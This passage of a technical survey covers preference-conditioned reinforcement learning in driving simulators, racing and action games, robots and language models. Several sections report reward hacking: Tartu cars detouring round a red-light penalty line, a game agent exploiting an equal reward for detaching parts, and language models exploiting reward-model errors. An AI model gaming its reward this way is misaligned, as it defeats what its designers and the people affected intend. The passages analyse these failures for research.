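or once in ten billion draws. BehaviorBench trained its conditioned policy for 100 billion steps in episodes of at most 91 steps, which makes about 1.1 billion draws. There is only about one chance in ten that such a combination came up even once.

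The cautious profile lies in such a corner. Nine of its values are at an end of their ranges, and its permitted arrival speed of 5 m/s is in the lowest tenth. The aggressive profile has five values at an end and four more in the lowest tenth or on its edge. Even the normal profile has three at an end, namely the collision weight, the off-road weight and the goal radius. Tartu's test setting puts seven of its eight random values at an end.

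However, any small box in a ten-dimensional space is rare, including one in the middle. What distinguishes a corner is that it has trained neighbours on only one side. Count a draw as nearby if each of its values lies within a quarter of the range from the profile's value. For a value in the middle, half of all draws qualify, but for a value at an end, only a quarter do. Multiplying over all ten values gives the following estimates for BehaviorBench:

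| Setting | Values at an end | Values in the outer tenth | Nearby draws in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of every range | 0 | 0 | 1.1 million |
| Normal | 3 | 3 | 130,000 |
| Aggressive | 5 | 9 | 5,300 |
| Cautious | 9 | 10 | 1,400 |

The middle of the weight ranges has nearly 800 times as many nearby draws as the cautious profile. The cautious profile still has 1,400 nearby episodes of up to nine seconds each, and the network doesn't have to learn each combination separately, because only a few weights matter in most situations. A car that never needs to reverse, for example, can ignore its reversing weight. If a decision depends on three weights, all three will be in the top tenth of their ranges once in a thousand draws, or about 1.1 million times in this training run. Where a weight's effect levels off, as the effect of Tartu's off-road weight does above 0.25, driving at the end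 of the range should hardly differ from driving well inside it.

Rare training at a corner of the weight range is a reason to test the policy there, but it isn't evidence that the policy fails. The cautious profile drives sensibly in many scenes, and its slightly higher collision rate has several plausible causes besides rare training.

The network can also learn from different weights than the ones the program draws. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with a simulated one-legged robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. The method it examines replaces the drawn weights with the trade-off the robot achieved. After many such falls, the critic has trained on a narrow cluster of weights, even though the program drew from the full range.

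The driving systems keep the weights as drawn, so they don't have this problem. But their training can still cover some combinations of weights and situations poorly. For example, very careful drivers rarely speed along the oncoming lane, so the network gets little training in being careful there. That combination may occur if an operator switches a reckless car to the cautious setting while it is overtaking.

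de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tried a sudden switch in Tetris. Halfway through a game of 1,000 steps, they moved all the weight from dropping pieces quickly and clearing combinations to rotating pieces. The agent soon rotated pieces much more often, after a short delay that they attribute to its LSTM. In a car, a similar delay would mean driving in the old style for a moment after the change.

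### Poor driving at ordinary settings

Training on a wide range of weights doesn't guarantee that the policy will drive well. Distelzweig and colleagues show scenes in which their conditioned cars behave unexpectedly, including an aggressive car in the wrong lane and a normal car that fails to complete a left turn. These are individual examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such behaviour occurs.

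The aggressive car may be driving against traffic because its weights penalize this so little. With an alignment weight of 0.001 and an extra speed factor of 0.1, driving against traffic at 10 m/s reduces its reward by 0.002 per second. Five seconds in the wrong lane subtract 0.01, a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. The same five seconds would subtract 0.45 from a normal car's reward and about 1.4 from a cautious car's. If the designer wanted a fast driver who stays in the correct lane, the profile needs a higher alignment weight, and more training at the present weights would not help.

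The failed left turn is harder to explain. A normal car gets no reward for being stuck, and none of its weights discourages left turns unusually strongly. The policy may have overestimated the risk of a collision, or it may not have learned that kind of turn properly. The starting policy of *CounterPlay* also got stuck often at the normal setting. Further training fixed many of these failures without enlarging the network, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the main cause.

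Distelzweig's team considers the odd behaviour a minor defect at most, because a robust planner should cope with imperfect traffic. That is reasonable when the policy controls the other cars in a simulation, but not when it drives a real car.

### Weights that do nothing or work backwards

A policy can also perform well overall while responding wrongly to one of its weights. To detect this, de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained conditioned agents in three games and tested each with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors. For each objective, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between its weight and the agent's return on it. A value of 1 means the returns rise in the same order as the weights, 0 means they show no overall tendency to rise or fall with the weights, and −1 means the order is reversed.

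| Game | Objective | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Combinations | 0.874 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.695 |
| Snake | Food | −0.160 |
| Snake | Corpses | −0.655 |
| Snake | Death | 0.959 |
| Battle arena | Death | 0.520 |
| Battle arena | Experience points | 0.737 |
| Battle arena | Towers | 0.056 |

In Tetris, all three weights worked as intended. In the battle arena, the tower weight had practically no effect, and in Snake, a higher weight on corpses tended to lower the return on corpses. All of these weight vectors came from the space the agents had trained on, so extrapolation can't explain these failures. The researchers suggest problems in the reward design, the training or the structure of the games.

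A user who turns up the corpse weight and gets a lower corpse return will be disappointed, but this result doesn't prove that the training failed. The three weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers at least one other. When several weights change together, the earlier proof doesn't rule out a single return moving the wrong way, even under the best policies.

The usual measures did not reveal these problems. An ordinary PPO agent that ignores the weights had a larger hypervolume than the conditioned agent in both Snake and the battle arena. Another common measure, the cosine similarity between weights and returns, was 0.783 for both agents in Snake. A driving benchmark that reports one score per policy would not detect a weight that has lost its effect either.

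### A gap in the red-light penalty

Some misbehaviour comes from the reward term itself. In an estimated 16% of the violations reviewed, the Tartu cars drove around a red light through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues represent a red light as a line across only the lane that enters the junction, and penalize any car that touches the line, so a car that drives around it can enter the junction on red without a penalty.

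These tests used the maximum red-light weight, and a higher one would not have helped, because the weight multiplies a term that is zero for a car that takes the detour. It could also make the detour more attractive. At the highest alignment weight, driving against traffic reduces a Tartu car's reward by 0.25 per second, so a two-second detour subtracts 0.5. Suppose waiting for the light would subtract more than that. The car then does best to drive straight over the line if its red-light weight is 0.2, and to go around if the weight is 1. Raising the weight reduces the number of cars that touch the line, as proved earlier, but does not keep them out of the junction.

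A higher alignment weight would discourage the detour, but that weight was at its maximum too. Raising it would also penalize cars that use the oncoming lane for a good reason, such as passing a parked lorry. The Tartu team instead proposes an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car comes from. This would require retraining the policy.

As far as the Tartu team can tell, GIGAFLOW modelled traffic lights and penalties in much the same way, yet its policy hardly ever ran red lights in CARLA. On the Leaderboard 1.0 routes, its violation rate was 0.01, compared with 2.20 for the Tartu Transformer. The different rule for lights that change while a car is crossing explains most of Tartu's violations, but it doesn't explain why GIGAFLOW's policy apparently never learned the detour. GIGAFLOW's longer training and different maps may be part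 of the reason.

A term missing from the reward has similar consequences. Tartu has no penalty for failing to stop at a stop sign, so no weight can make the car obey that rule. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations that the researchers watched, the car didn't need to interact with anyone else at the junction. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had mostly learned to give way when necessary, but not to stop at every stop sign as the traffic rule requires.

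### The reckless drivers remain in the network

During training, some of GIGAFLOW's cars are likely to run traffic lights, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that "a rare few" are willing to drive against the traffic. All of these drivers share one network, and changing the conditioning vector is enough to reproduce any of them. This is useful in a simulator, but in a deployed car a wrong vector could turn a careful driver into a reckless one without any change to the network.

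A simple software fault could cause unexpected behaviour if, for example, a program fails to load the reward weights and replaces them with zeros. If this happens before rescaling, a BehaviorBench car will drive as if there were no penalty for leaving the road and only the speed-dependent part of the collision penalty existed. If it happens after rescaling, the zeros represent the middle of each range, including a collision weight of 1.5, and the car will drive much more moderately. An attacker or a careless passenger could cause the same harm through a badly designed menu.

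One such mistake, switching the starting policy of *CounterPlay* from normal to aggressive, raised its at-fault collisions only slightly. But the aggressive profile still has a collision weight of 0.2, and the test scenes have no red lights to run. In Tartu's training traffic, cars with very low collision weights were involved in a large share of the crashes.

A policy trained on a single careful setting may have other faults, but it has no input that selects a reckless style.

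### Restricting the inputs

The easiest protection is to clip every weight to its training range before the network receives it. This prevents an input of 1,200, but the operator who entered 15 for lane alignment would get the maximum of 0.025 without learning of the mistake. If the car is parked, rejecting the vector and showing an error is better. A moving car could switch to a vector that has already passed its tests.

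Clipping each weight to its training range does not prevent rare or reckless combinations. The aggressive profile would pass unchanged because all its weights are within range. A designer can set stricter limits for the deployed car, such as a minimum collision weight of 2, or accept only a short list of tested weight vectors. Passengers then cannot select from the full range, but training can still use it to create varied traffic.

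### Testing a grid of settings

Limiting the choice also makes it practical to test everything a user can select. At 8,000 drives per weight vector, testing a slider with eleven positions takes 88,000 drives. Testing just every combination of the two ends of ten ranges means 1,024 vectors, or about 8.2 million drives.

A small change in a weight can reverse a decision, so the car may behave well at two neighbouring slider positions and badly between them. Testers should add some random points between the grid points or restrict the slider to tested positions. They should also measure specific faults, such as time spent in the wrong lane, because an average score can hide them. A fault that never occurs in 8,000 independent drives could still have a true rate of nearly 0.04%. The uncertainty is greater in BehaviorBench because its 8,000 drives reuse the same 1,000 scenes in eight kinds of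 traffic.

A tester can use the rank correlations from the game experiments to check whether each weight has the effect its label describes. Driving weights usually have no fixed sum, so the tester can vary one at a time. A clearly negative correlation would then point to a training fault, because optimal policies can't produce one when the surroundings stay the same.

A stricter check compares how the policy drives when given different weight vectors. The best policy for a vector w earns at least as much reward under w as any other policy. A tester can therefore drive the same scenes with several input vectors, record each reward term separately, and score all the drives with w. If the car consistently scores higher when the network receives a vector other than w, the network hasn't learned to drive well at w. For instance, moving each of the cautious profile's values a tenth of the way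 towards the middle would show whether the corner itself causes trouble. This check can't detect a gap in the reward, because a car that dodges the red-light line still scores well under w.

### More training at the deployed setting

A designer who knows the deployment settings before training can draw those settings more often. Giving the cautious profile to 1% of BehaviorBench's cars would produce 11 million draws of exactly that vector, while the other 99% could still have random weights. The other styles would lose little training time, and the traffic would stay varied.

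Fine-tuning after training can serve the same purpose, but whether it helps depends on which examples the policy learns from and how it learns from them. In one version of *CounterPlay*, the policy retried its failures using only the normal profile and learned from the successful attempts. Its score fell from 58.5 to 54.2. Ordinary PPO updates on recoveries found with all five profiles instead raised the score to 61.4, and the full method, which copies the successful driver's action probabilities, reached 66.6.

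Training at one setting also affects the others, because they share a network. When the researchers taught the policy to drive aggressively at the normal setting, at-fault collisions rose at the normal, halfway and aggressive settings. An operator who fine-tunes one setting needs to retest all the others.

Narrowing the whole distribution is a more drastic option. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that language models given their preferences in the prompt become easier to steer when the training distribution is narrower. For a self-play policy, a narrower distribution of weights would also make the surrounding drivers more alike, which could be a drawback that language models don't face.

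### Rules outside the policy

A separate program can check the car's planned movements and block dangerous ones, whatever weights the policy receives. For example, it could block any path through a junction while the light is red. This would stop the Tartu car's detour without retraining, if the program can determine where the junction begins and which light applies.

The hybrid planner of Distelzweig and colleagues works partly in this way, because the learned policy takes over only when the rule-based planner finds no acceptable path. Each decision takes well under the available 100 milliseconds. The hybrid simulates the policy's actions with other vehicles kept at their present speed. In the interactive scenes, simulating more than one second ahead gradually lowered the score, probably because this assumption makes the planner too cautious.

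Outside rules can also cause new failures. Among aggressive cars in the interactive scenes, the hybrid reduced at-fault collisions from 0.9% to 0.2%, but the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.3% to 2.8%. Among normal cars, that rate rose from 0.5% to 2.0%. The rule-based planner alone left the road in 4.7% and 6.3% of these scenes, respectively, so it seems to be the source of the problem. Distelzweig's team tested the hybrid with an unconditioned policy, so it is still unknown how well such rules would restrain a conditioned policy given a reckless vector.

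### Removing the unwanted styles

If a car needs only one driving style, its designer can build the reward weights into the network. The network's first layer multiplies its inputs by learned numbers and adds a constant. Fixed reward weights always contribute the same amount to that sum, so the designer can add this amount to the constant and delete the reward-weight inputs. The car drives exactly as before, but an error in the reward weights can no longer change its style. For a car with three styles, the designer could store three sets of constants and offer no styles in between.

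Distillation goes further by training a new network to copy the old one at the chosen setting. If the new network doesn't take reward weights as inputs and learns only from careful driving, nothing in its training teaches it the reckless styles. It can still make mistakes in situations missing from its examples.

The distillation experiments in *CounterPlay* tested a weaker version of this remedy because they kept the conditioning input. Copying the cautious driver into the normal setting halved at-fault collisions there, although further self-play alone achieved most of that reduction. The score at the aggressive setting barely changed, so the aggressive style had become safer but had not disappeared.

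A distilled network also inherits its teacher's faults at the chosen setting. A copy of the Tartu policy would probably learn to drive around red lights as well, unless its designers removed examples of this from the training data or first retrained the teacher with a better penalty.

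## The same method in games, robots and language models

Researchers have also trained conditioned policies to race in video games, control walking robots and write text. The basic method is the same as in driving, but the robots and language models are not trained among copies of themselves, so conditioning does not give them varied traffic to learn from. It is useful because people can adjust the behaviour after training.

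### Racing styles in Gran Turismo

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents for Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. They split the reward into a fixed part for racing well and an adjustable part for style:

reward = task reward + θ₁ × style term 1 + θ₂ × style term 2 + …

The θ values form the conditioning vector. The task reward sets the scale for them, as the goal reward does in driving. The team trained the styles in three separate set-ups, each on its own track:

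| Set-up | Inputs | How the program draws them |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Four weights on tyre slip | Half exactly 0, a quarter from −0.4 to 0, a quarter from 0 to 5 |
| Race strategy | Weights on overtaking and defending | 0 to 2 |
| Race strategy | Weight on saving tyres | 10% exactly 0, 45% from −60 to 0, 45% from 0 to 12,000 |
| Race strategy | Weight on saving fuel | 10% exactly 0, 45% from −3 to 0, 45% from 0 to 105 |
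| Aggressiveness | Distance margins to other cars | 0 to 2 m lengthwise, 0 to 1 m sideways |

The weight ranges for slip, tyres and fuel extend below zero, unlike those in the driving systems. Capobianco and colleagues wanted the agent to learn a spectrum of behaviours rather than an average that only partly suits both zero and positive weights. Extending the ranges also means that the agent trains on values on both sides of zero, whereas the extreme settings of the driving profiles have trained values on only one side.

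A user can delay a pit stop by as much as 60% by raising the weight on tyres or fuel. The maximum saving adds two to three seconds per lap. Suppose a car at full pace has to stop after 10 laps. In a 16-lap race, maximum saving could avoid the stop but would add 32 to 48 seconds, so it is worthwhile only if a stop takes longer than that. In a 12-lap race, a smaller weight might be enough to avoid the stop.

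The aggressiveness inputs are distance margins rather than weights, and a car loses reward when it comes closer to a rival than its margins allow. In five-car races, agents with smaller sideways margins overtook more, blocked more and won more often, but also had more collisions.

During training, all cars in an episode had the same margins, so an agent could have learned to predict its rivals' behavior from its own margins. The test races mixed cars with different margins, and the margins still had the intended effect.

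### What conditioning costs in a second game

Capobianco and colleagues tested how much performance an agent gives up by learning many styles, using Horizon Forbidden West, an action game in which the player fights animal-like machines. They compared an agent that has 18 style weights, for example on fighting at close range or setting traps, with five specialists, each trained for one style. The style score is the share of damage done in the requested way or, when the style is removing canisters from the machines, the share of canisters removed.

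| Requested style | Style score, conditioned | Style score, specialist | Wins, conditioned | Wins, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close combat | 0.90 | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 95% |
| One particular gun | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 91% |
| Electric shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 99% | 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% | 65% |

In the first three styles, the specialists' win rate was three percentage points higher. In the last two, the conditioned agent won far more often, although the shock specialist followed its style more closely. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles helped the agent explore and learn a better representation of the game.

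Unlike in the driving systems, the program sets all style weights except one to zero in 87% of training episodes. Drawing all 18 independently made the agent perform significantly worse in tests that each requested a single style. Independent draws suit driving better because a car has to avoid collisions, stay on the road and obey traffic lights all at once.

The program also learns from stored experience, recalculating the style reward for each stored step under four other random style vectors. A fight with a bow can then teach the network what the same actions would be worth to an agent asked to use traps. Without this technique, both the win rate and the style score fell significantly. The driving systems can't reuse their data as freely because they use PPO, which learns from actions that the current policy has just chosen under the weights it received.

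Capobianco and colleagues also used the game to test combinations that almost never occurred in training. They requested 16 valid pairs, each combining a weapon or trap with a type of elemental damage, such as fire. The requested weapon did the most damage of any weapon in 15 pairs, and the requested element did the most of any element in 12. This is encouraging for rare weight combinations in driving, but the two requests in each pair do not conflict. A car with maximum weights on both comfort and collisions may have to choose between a comfortable ride and avoiding a collision.

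### Tuning a real robot

Work on robots began with inputs that describe the movement. *Walk These Ways* (2022) conditioned a robot's policy on gait parameters instead of reward weights. Similarly, the simulated humanoid of Capobianco and colleagues takes as input a step length between 0.3 and 0.65 metres and one of three arm poses. After about 1,000 rounds of training, it met each kind of request about 95% of the time.

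Such inputs specify the result directly, as a car's preferred lane position does. They are less useful for problems the designer did not anticipate, such as a tremor that appears only on the real machine. A reward weight can help if some term in the reward penalizes the tremor.

In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) used reward weights to tune a two-legged robot that imitates recorded human movements. Six reward terms measure how well the robot matches the recording, for example in its leg joints or speed, and a seventh rewards smooth motion. The terms conflict because the robot's body can't reproduce a person's movements exactly. For example, matching a fast dance more closely makes the robot jitter.

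The program draws seven non-negative weights that add up to 1, with all such lists equally likely. Every term also contains a constant bonus c for not falling. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted bonuses always add up to

w₁c + w₂c + … + w₇c = c

No draw can therefore remove the robot's reason to stay upright. Unlike GIGAFLOW's critic, this one estimates a separate return for each term.

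With equal reward weights, the real robot's joints jittered much more during a dance than the simulated robot's. Alegre and colleagues raised the smoothness weight, which reduced the jitter and brought the real movement closer to the simulated one. They could not have learned from simulation alone how much smoothness the real robot needed. With a conditioned policy, they could change the weight and immediately see the result.

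They used the same approach for a double pirouette, which an earlier controller with fixed weights could not perform. The robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build enough spin, and a higher weight on smoothness towards the end. Finding these weights took about a day. Training takes five days, so trying ten settings by retraining would have taken 50 days.

The team also trained a second network to choose the weights from moment to moment. In simulation, this reduced the average joint error from 10.02 to 9.55 degrees.

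An ordinary PPO policy trained only on equal weights learned faster than the conditioned policy and reached a higher total reward at those weights. Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap.

Engineers could tune a real car's comfort weight in much the same way, because passengers feel its effect on every drive. The collision weight is harder to tune because it mainly affects how the car drives in rare and dangerous situations.

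### Weights for a language model

A language model is also a policy. It observes a prompt, and its actions are the pieces of text that make up the response. Developers often train it with a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of responses to give better ones higher scores. The language model then learns to write high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

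With several reward models, a user can choose how much each score counts. Suppose two answers receive these scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Short | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the long answer scores 0.74 and the short one 0.70. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the long answer scores 0.60 and the short one 0.76. A conditioned model should learn to write the long answer with the first set of weights and the short one with the second.

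In *Conditional Language Policy* (2024), Wang, Kidambi and colleagues developed a general framework for training such a model. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the framework feeds the reward weights into the model's attention layers, where each word gathers information from the others. Wang and colleagues found that it produced better trade-offs than existing methods in tests on two summarization datasets.

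*One Model for All* instead writes the weights in front of the prompt. It also adds a penalty when the reward scores differ too much from the requested weights. In a small game about fishing and gathering wood, policies trained on the weighted sum alone mostly pursued one of the two goals, while this method produced mixtures close to the requested ones.

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put desired scores into the prompt, which makes their method closer to return conditioning. They score existing responses with each reward model, add those scores to the prompts and train the language model to reproduce the responses. They then have the model respond to prompts with high target scores and train it further on the better responses. This took about 10% of the GPU-hours of a reinforcement learning baseline.

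A user of this method still specifies weights, which the program converts into target scores. With two rewards, a weight of at least 0.5 sets the target for that reward to the highest score in the training data. A weight of 0.2 gives a target 40% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. A single response may not be able to reach both targets.

### Averaging separately trained models

*Rewarded soups* (2023) obtains intermediate styles without conditioning. Developers train one model for each reward and then average the models' parameters:

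parameters = w₁ × parameters of model 1 + w₂ × parameters of model 2 + …

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, every parameter lies 30% of the way from the first model to the second. The averaged model is a single network of the usual size. But no model is trained at intermediate weights, so nothing corrects the averaged model if it performs badly there.

The models normally start from the same pretrained network, which makes their parameters comparable. The same parameter may serve different purposes in two driving policies trained from different random starting points, so averaging them may produce a policy that can't drive at all.

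*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) combines averaging with conditioning. Its method, LambdaMix, keeps the original model frozen and adds an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each reward. The user's weights determine how the adapters are mixed. During training, the same weights also determine how much each reward counts, so the adapters learn to work together in different mixtures.

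LambdaMix has no critic. For each prompt, it generates eight responses with the same reward weights and compares each one with the rest of the group. Before applying the weights, it standardizes each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

This makes a weight's effect depend on the other answers in the group. If seven of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, the wrong one gets a standardized score of about −2.5. If four are correct, each wrong one gets about −0.9. The same mistake therefore counts more than two and a half times as much in the first group, even though the user's weight is the same. In GIGAFLOW, by contrast, a given red-light weight always sets the same penalty.

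Karouzos and Aletras found that standardization improved hypervolume (coverage of the trade-offs) on all four models they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. It helped only two of the four models in a maths task and neither of the two models in a rewriting task.

### When each approach does better

Karouzos and Aletras compared the costs of several approaches on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters:

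| Method | Training runs | Responses written in training | Added parameters | Available settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| Averaging two models | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

LambdaMix reached a higher hypervolume than every averaging method on all four models, both in the helpfulness and harmlessness task and in the maths task, where the model also had to follow instructions about format, length or wording. In the helpfulness and harmlessness task on the two larger Qwen models, whichever setting any other method used, some LambdaMix setting scored better on at least one measure and no worse on the other.

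Averaging is more attractive when suitable models already exist, because it needs no further training. It was also competitive at some settings in the rewriting task, where the nine-billion-parameter model had to remove clues about a writer's age or occupation while keeping the original wording.

Conditioning doesn't guarantee control either. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights in the prompt moved the average helpfulness score by only 0.30, compared with 1.93 for LambdaMix. For harmlessness, the scores moved by 0.38 and 1.98. Karouzos and Aletras point out that a model has to learn how numbers in a prompt should affect its response, whereas LambdaMix changes the parameters directly.

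They also tested which part of the method produces this control. In one version, they varied the reward weights during training but kept the mixture of adapters fixed, so the model had no information about the current weights. Changing the mixture afterwards moved helpfulness by only 0.14, which fits the earlier argument that a policy without access to the reward weights can only learn to act on their average. In another version, they varied the mixture during training but kept the reward weights equal, and helpfulness moved by 0.12.

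### Rewards from a simulator and rewards from a model

A driving simulator tracks the position of every car, so it can calculate whether two have collided. Answers to the maths task can be checked almost as directly, because a program compares the final answer with the correct one. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 47% to 95% as the weight on accuracy increased, while compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%.

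A reward can be calculated exactly and still fail to capture what the designer wants. In Horizon, the agent got the same reward for detaching a machine's parts as for destroying them. It learned to use explosives that often removed several parts at once, which Capobianco and colleagues call "a crude strategy". The Tartu cars that drove around the red-light line exploited a similar flaw. But a programmer can inspect the rule that calculates such a reward, find the flaw and fix it.

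The scores for helpfulness and harmlessness come from trained networks, whose mistakes are harder to find. Karouzos and Aletras show three responses from a model to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined to answer and scored 10.6 for harmlessness. With equal weights, it explained how scarcity creates pressure, warned against fake countdown timers and scored 5.8. With all the weight on helpfulness, it explained how a high "original price" makes a discount look better and scored 7.8.

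The last response therefore counts as less harmful than the balanced one, although the model had no incentive to avoid harm. This may be a reasonable judgement about two different techniques or a mistake by the reward model, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Training can make such mistakes worse, because it favours any response that scores highly, even if the high score comes from an error. The risk is probably greatest when one reward model gets all the weight, since no other score can offset its errors. *Rewarded soups* reports that averaging models can reduce the effects of a badly specified reward. The penalty for moving away from the original model also limits how much training can change the language model to raise its score.

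In the rewriting task, the same language model rated the privacy of the texts during training and in the final test. A rewrite that the model wrongly rated as private would have scored as well as one that protected the writer. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that their scores do not prove that the rewritten texts protect privacy.

They also warn that users can lower the weight on harmlessness, and recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. A driving team can test settings by counting crashes in a simulator. A language team needs human raters or an independently trained judge, because a response that exploits the reward model would also pass a test scored by that model.
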